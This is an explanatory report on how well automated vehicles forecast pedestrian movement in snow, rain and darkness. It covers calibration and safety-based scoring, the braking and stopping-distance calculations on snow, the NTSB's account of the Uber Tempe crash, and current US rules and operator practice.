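Virtual reality can supply examples of pedestrian behaviour in snow without waiting for winter, but the virtual snow isn't slippery. Kalatian and Farooq didn't test whether a network trained on virtual crossings works on real ones, so the gain from virtual data on real snowy streets is unknown.

Simulation produces far more data, but simulated people behave only as programmed. In *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025) trained a pedestrian predictor, TrajICL, on a large synthetic dataset. For each forecast, it also receives a few example paths from the new setting, chosen for their similarity to the current case. On several public benchmarks, it outperformed models that other researchers had retrained for each setting.

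For snow, the examples may matter more than the synthetic data. A vehicle that had tracked some pedestrians on a snowy morning could use their paths as examples for later forecasts without retraining. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it wouldn't help with the first pedestrians of the day.

### Changing the images

Software can add snow to a daytime video or make it look like night, to train detectors and image-based predictors on those conditions. This helps only partly, even with detection, as it did for the drone detectors retrained on darkened images.

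Adding generated snow to video clips changes how the scene looks but not how the people in it walk. If the edited clips are labelled "snow", training no longer leaves the snow weight at a random value, but it teaches the network that people move in snow exactly as they do on dry ground. If people in a real snowy town walked a fifth slower, at 1.12 metres per second instead of 1.4, a network trained on the edited clips would place a pedestrian 0.56 metres too far into the road after two seconds of walking, even if it correctly forecast when they would set off.

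Another approach is to clean up bad images before making the forecast. Elgazwy, Elgazzar and Khamis (2025), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions in Adverse Weather With Self-Attention Models*, put an enhancement stage in front of a crossing predictor. A related thesis, *Intention prediction of pedestrians in challenging weather conditions using deep learning*, describes a system that assesses the quality of each frame, improves it if necessary, and then uses ready-made networks to extract the person's pose, track and surroundings.

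Elgazwy and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on JAAD, and short computation times. But most JAAD clips show clear daytime scenes, so an overall score can't show how much the image enhancement helped in rain. A convincing test would compare the same predictor with and without enhancement on the rainy clips alone. Enhancement could make a blurred person easier to detect and track, but it can't show whether the rain will make that person hurry or wait.

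### Widening the uncertainty

A predictor can also output a region instead of a point. Suppose its training data give a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for sideways errors, so its 95% region extends 0.59 metres to each side. If the real errors in snow have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, that region contains the person only 67% of the time. Doubling the region's width restores 95% coverage but doesn't make the central forecast more accurate. A planner can slow the vehicle when the region is wider.

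It is hard to know when to widen the predicted range, because the network learned the 0.3 metres from the same training data. One method trains several networks from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as a warning. On Shifts, averaging five networks cut the error in new cities by 6% for behavioural cloning and 3% for the deep imitative model. However, the predictors' uncertainty barely distinguished new cities from dry Moscow, with an AUC of 51% to 53%, where 50% is chance.

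Gesnouin and colleagues tested whether crossing predictors' stated confidence matches how often they are right. They sorted the forecasts into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For each type of predictor, the outputs of three versions with different training sets were averaged. On the full JAAD dataset, PCPA and ResNet, a standard image network, had nearly the same AUC (0.64 and 0.63), but their calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.04. PCPA's confidence was therefore off by 12 percentage points on average and ResNet's by 4, a difference that comparing AUC alone would not show.

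Pretraining on a large general dataset can improve calibration. Gesnouin and colleagues found that a video network pretrained on sports clips gave much better calibrated crossing forecasts on PIE and JAAD than the same network started from random weights. The pretrained network is less likely to be confidently wrong, but sports clips contain no information about when people step off an icy kerb.

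## How prediction errors turn into braking and speed decisions

The planning module compares the vehicle's planned path with pedestrians' forecast positions at each moment, and slows or steers the vehicle if the two overlap. A forecast error matters when it changes the result of this comparison.

Take the woman at the kerb again. A vehicle 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.35-metre lane passes over the strip between 0.8 and 2.6 metres from the kerb. These three forecasts are all wrong by 1.7 metres:

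| Forecast position after 2 s | True position after 2 s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| At the kerb | 1.7 m into the road | The vehicle keeps its speed and may hit her |
| 1.7 m into the road | At the kerb | The vehicle brakes for nothing |
| At the kerb | 1.7 m back on the pavement | None |

Average and final displacement error are the same in all three cases, but the dangerous case is when the person ends up closer to the vehicle's path than forecast.

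Needless braking also does some harm, because a following driver may run into the back of the vehicle. If a collision costs $C$, needless braking costs $B$ and the pedestrian will be in the path with probability $p$, braking is the better choice when

$$p\,C > (1-p)\,B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a collision is 100 times as bad as needless braking, the vehicle should brake whenever $p$ exceeds about 1%. The braking decision can therefore depend on the forecast's uncertainty even when the central forecast is right. Suppose a predictor places the woman at the kerb, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres towards or away from the road. The chance that she will be in the vehicle's path is 0.5%, so the vehicle keeps its speed. With a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the chance is 10%, and the vehicle should slow down. If 0.6 metres is correct in snow, a network that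 still outputs the 0.3 metres it learned on dry streets would understate the chance 20-fold.

### Bosch's comfort zone and safety-based score

In 2020, Herman and colleagues at Bosch examined what a planner needs from a pedestrian forecast, in an early attempt to score predictors by their effect on driving. They started with human drivers, using 2,238 recorded cases of someone crossing in front of the approaching test vehicle. For each case, they calculated the smallest time gap, meaning the time the vehicle would have needed to reach the person at its current speed. The median was 2.84 seconds, a quarter of the gaps were below 2.09 seconds, and the smallest were about 0.6 seconds.

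In one example, a pedestrian took 1.9 seconds to cross the vehicle's three-metre corridor. The driver kept the gap above two seconds by braking lightly. At constant speed, the gap would have shrunk to half a second.

Herman and colleagues therefore proposed a comfort zone that covers the next three seconds of the vehicle's path. The vehicle should brake if it expects a pedestrian to be inside this zone, now or later. That requires forecasts of at least three seconds, and longer ones if the vehicle is to slow down gently. It also requires a probability distribution rather than a single path:

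$$P^{\text{zone}}_{t+T} = \int_{x \,\in\, \text{zone}_{t+T}} p(x_{t+T}\mid \text{past track, context})\;dx$$

In-ROI Sensitivity uses the probability that a pedestrian will be inside a region of interest (ROI) $T$ seconds from now. It is the share of true entries into the region that the predictor detects at a fixed rate of false alarms. That rate is set higher for longer horizons, where a mistaken reaction means only gentle braking.

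| Horizon | False alarms allowed | Caught with past motion only | Caught with motion and map | Caught with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5% | 96.1% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 2 s | 5% | 84.6% | 90.7% | 93.5% |
| 3 s | 10% | 85.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| 4 s | 15% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 93.3% |

At four seconds, the extra inputs cut the share of missed entries by 61%, from 17.4% to 6.7%, but reduced the average displacement error by only 15%. The usual error measures may therefore greatly understate how useful road layout and other context are to a planner.

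The two kinds of score can also rank predictors in opposite order. In an invented scene, a pedestrian walking along the pavement towards a zebra crossing has three possible paths. A forecast with one blurred path had a lower, and so better, average displacement error (2.64) than the true three-way distribution (3.22). The true distribution had the higher, and so better, Bosch score (0.298 against 0.197). A forecast that misplaced only the path along the pavement also scored 0.298, because that path never enters the vehicle's zone.

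The false-alarm rates are more useful for comparing predictors than for judging how one would perform on a road. At ten forecasts a second, a rate of 2.5% would produce one false alarm every four seconds on average while someone was near the vehicle's path, though in practice the alarms would come in clusters. The three-second zone is based on data from one autumn in southern Germany, and it varies with the vehicle's speed but not with the road surface.

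Later safety-focused scores, such as Avineri and colleagues' count of large misses and Navarro and colleagues' count of forecast collisions, do not account for the vehicle's stopping distance.

### Stopping on snow

A vehicle that travels at speed $v$ and starts to brake after a delay $t_d$ needs this much time and distance to stop:

$$t = t_d + \frac{v}{\mu g} \qquad d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

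Here $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared and $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road. For a dry road, a value of 0.7 is cautious. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the Uber vehicle in Tempe could have braked at an average of 0.92 $g$ on the dry road. Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 $g$. For packed snow, the example assumes 0.2, a typical engineering value. Friction on real snow varies, and on ice it can be about half as high.

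With a half-second delay before braking, a vehicle at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) needs 0.5 + 8.3 / (0.7 × 9.81) = 1.7 seconds to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. On snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 4.7 seconds. It would need 3.3 seconds at a coefficient of 0.3 and 9.0 seconds at 0.1.

The vehicle could still hit someone at any point during that time, so a forecast that covers the whole manoeuvre has to reach nearly three times as far ahead on snow as on the dry road. A shorter forecast is enough for a single person on a known course. The vehicle has to start reacting while it is still $d$ metres away, a distance it would cover in $d/v$ seconds at constant speed. This minimum warning time is 1.1 seconds on the dry road and 2.6 seconds on snow.

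Most of the tests on dashcam data, including those on PIE, JAAD and IDD-PeD, forecast 1.5 to about 2 seconds ahead. That is long enough for the minimum warning at 30 km/h on a dry road but not on snow. Some studies forecast further ahead, including the Bosch study at four seconds and Snapshot at six seconds on Argoverse 2. But even Bosch's best network had an average error of 0.47 metres at one second, 0.95 at two and 1.47 at three. At those rates, the error would be about 0.5 metres at the dry-road warning time and 1.3 metres at the snow warning time, even if snow didn't affect how people walk or how well the sensors track them.

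In the first example, the woman at the kerb is 0.4 metres into the road one second after the forecast begins and 1.0 metre after 1.5 seconds, so she enters the vehicle's strip after about 1.3 seconds. On a dry road, a vehicle at 30 km/h can stop just in time if it reacts to her first step. On snow, it would have to start reacting 1.3 seconds before she moves, when her track shows only a person standing still.

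The remedy under the vehicle's control is speed. To bring the stopping time on snow back to the 1.7 seconds of the dry road, the speed has to fall in proportion to the friction:

$$v_{\text{snow}} = 30 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} = 8.6 \text{ km/h}$$

Matching the stopping distance instead of the stopping time allows a higher speed. Solving $0.5\,v + v^2/(2 \times 0.2 \times 9.81) = 9.2$ gives 5.1 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

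| Road and speed | Stopping time | Stopping distance | Minimum warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 30 km/h | 1.7 s | 9.2 m | 1.1 s |
| Snow, 30 km/h | 4.7 s | 21.9 m | 2.6 s |
| Snow, 18 km/h | 3.1 s | 9.2 m | 1.8 s |
| Snow, 8.6 km/h | 1.7 s | 2.6 m | 1.1 s |

The right speed is 18 km/h when something already in the road comes into view at a fixed distance, such as a person standing in fog. When a person may step off the kerb at any moment, the warning time matters, and the vehicle must slow to 8.6 km/h to restore the dry-road margin. Driving a whole route at that speed would obstruct traffic, but the vehicle could slow down where people stand close to the road.

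A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h on a dry road can stop if it starts to react 9.2 metres from a person. If it does the same on snow, it is still moving at 25 km/h when it reaches them. Bosch's three-second zone gives some protection because it is 25 metres long at 30 km/h, but above about 35 km/h on snow, the stopping distance is longer than the zone.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The software was driving at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), and one person sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

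The sensors found the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software then did with the detections:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the two forecasts above |
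| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays where it is, partly in the Uber's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the Uber's lane |

Two design choices produced these forecasts. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions it needed to calculate her speed. It also assumed typical goals based on the label, so it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects, which had no goal, would stay still. The software could predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it consistently labeled the person a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalkers.

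She walked fairly steadily across the road, so even the constant-velocity model would probably have predicted that she would be in the vehicle's lane if it had received an unbroken track of her.

The late forecast left the vehicle too little time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a vehicle at that speed must start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach a person to stop in time, but the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, and relied on the supervisor to respond. After that second it slowed the vehicle only gently, because it was designed not to brake at the maximum when that could soften a collision but not prevent it.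 The vehicle hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed other factors, including Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

Darkness probably contributed less to the software's failure than its forecasts of her path did. The woman became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, but radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before.

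Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded if Uber hadn't switched it off. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear before it arrived, even though it started braking only 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors.

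Uber later changed its software to keep an object's track when the object's label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The operational design domain

If a vehicle predicts pedestrian movement poorly in some conditions, its operator can keep it out of those conditions or make it drive more slowly in them. The stated limits on where and how the vehicle drives are called its operational design domain. US federal policy introduced the term in 2016 and lists speed range, roads, area and environmental conditions as limits to define.

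If the predictor is reliable for $H$ seconds and the vehicle must be able to stop within that time, then by the braking formula its speed should not exceed $\mu g\,(H - t_d)$. With a two-second forecast, the maximum speeds are 37 km/h on a dry road and 11 km/h on snow. With a four-second forecast, they rise to 87 and 25 km/h.

Uber tested its automated vehicles in Tempe at up to 45 miles per hour. It excluded highways, heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow, but did not restrict testing in the dark. It allowed testing on roads where people crossed mid-block, although its software could not handle such crossings reliably. The software enforced only the map of approved routes, so the supervisors had to judge the weather.

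A vehicle without a supervisor has to detect when it is leaving its domain, for instance when rain turns to snow during a trip. The Shifts results showed that a network's own uncertainty is a poor signal for this, so direct measurements such as wheel slip and air temperature are safer to rely on.

### What operators do in snow, rain and darkness

Waymo describes its winter preparations in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and when it detects low traction, the vehicle slows down and accelerates and brakes more gently. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear, and vehicles share what they measure with the rest of the fleet in the city. By October 2025, the company had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, including in Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also practises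 handling loss of traction on closed courses and in simulation.

The company also writes that it sets clear guidelines for when its vehicles operate in local conditions, but the post gives no limits for snow depth, visibility or speed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its vehicles slow down by close to the roughly 40% to 70% that the snow example requires.

The coming winter will test these preparations with passengers. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported that the service would open there on 1 September to selected users of the company's app. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that both Waymo and Tesla had robotaxis on the streets of Detroit by November. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, a difference that could matter at night and in snow.

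Waymo has stopped its service in heavy rain. On 18 November, several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped service throughout the Bay Area before the next storm, citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Flooding was the reason both times, so the pauses are not evidence that Waymo found its pedestrian forecasts unreliable in rain.

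Regulators can also limit the conditions in which automated vehicles operate. California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, after incidents that included three of its driverless cars entering an active construction zone.

Darkness seldom counts as a reason to stop. Waymo carries passengers at night, and even Uber's experimental vehicles had no light restriction in 2018.

### What US rules require at night

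The main US rule on braking for pedestrians, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, covers new cars and light trucks, not just automated ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024. It requires vehicles to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 miles per hour (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

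With the friction and delay values from the snow example, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour must react 40 metres before reaching a person to stop in time on a dry road, and 113 metres before on snow. The requirements that Harris and colleagues list cover light and speed but not snow or rain.

The rule is final, but its deadline may change. Carmakers petitioned against the rule, and NHTSA left it largely unchanged in November 2024. Their trade association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold at the government's request. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking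 for data on false braking. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change after public comment.

The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group also finds it confusing that the same department wants to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

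Passing such a test would be weak evidence of how well a vehicle forecasts several seconds ahead. As Herman and colleagues note, emergency braking systems usually look only one to two seconds ahead and assume simple motion. They act as a last resort after a longer forecast has failed. The NTSB credited Uber with adding this kind of backup after the crash by making Volvo's braking system available while Uber's own software was driving.

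### Whether to restrict operation or keep driving

The argument for restricting automated vehicles in rare conditions is that little can be known in advance about how safe they are there. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than this. In October 2025, Waymo reported over 100 million driverless miles, but only tens of thousands in snow. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so they would allow a comparison sooner, but even they are rare over tens of thousands of miles. The predictors' weaknesses also support restriction, since the public datasets contain hardly any crossings in snow and vehicles need longer forecasts there because they take longer to stop.

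But a restriction improves safety only if the alternative is safer. Someone who can't get a robotaxi on a snowy night may drive, and human drivers also struggle in snow and darkness. They also react more slowly. Assuming a delay of 1.5 seconds for a person and 0.5 for an automated vehicle, the stopping distances from 30 km/h are:

| Road | Person | Automated vehicle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
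| Dry | 17.6 m | 9.2 m | 48% shorter |
| Snow | 30.2 m | 21.9 m | 28% shorter |

The automated vehicle stops 8.3 metres shorter than a person would on both surfaces. That is a smaller share of the stopping distance on snow, because the car covers most of that distance while braking. On snow, a person would have to drive at 24 km/h to stop in the same distance as the automated vehicle does from 30 km/h. The advantage disappears if the automated vehicle detects the pedestrian a second later than a person would, or if the person sees a reason to slow down that the predictor misses.

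The Tempe crash provides evidence for both positions. Radar and lidar detected the pedestrian in the dark more than five seconds before impact, while the human supervisor was looking at her phone. But the software failed to act on the detections in time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The behavior of a supervisor with little to do is also weak evidence of how an ordinary driver would behave.

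None of this shows whether today's automated vehicles hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do in snow or at night. Comparing them would require pedestrian injury rates per mile for both, from the same streets, hours and weather. A citywide comparison would favour robotaxis if operators stop them during the worst storms while people keep driving, because only the human figures would include those hours.
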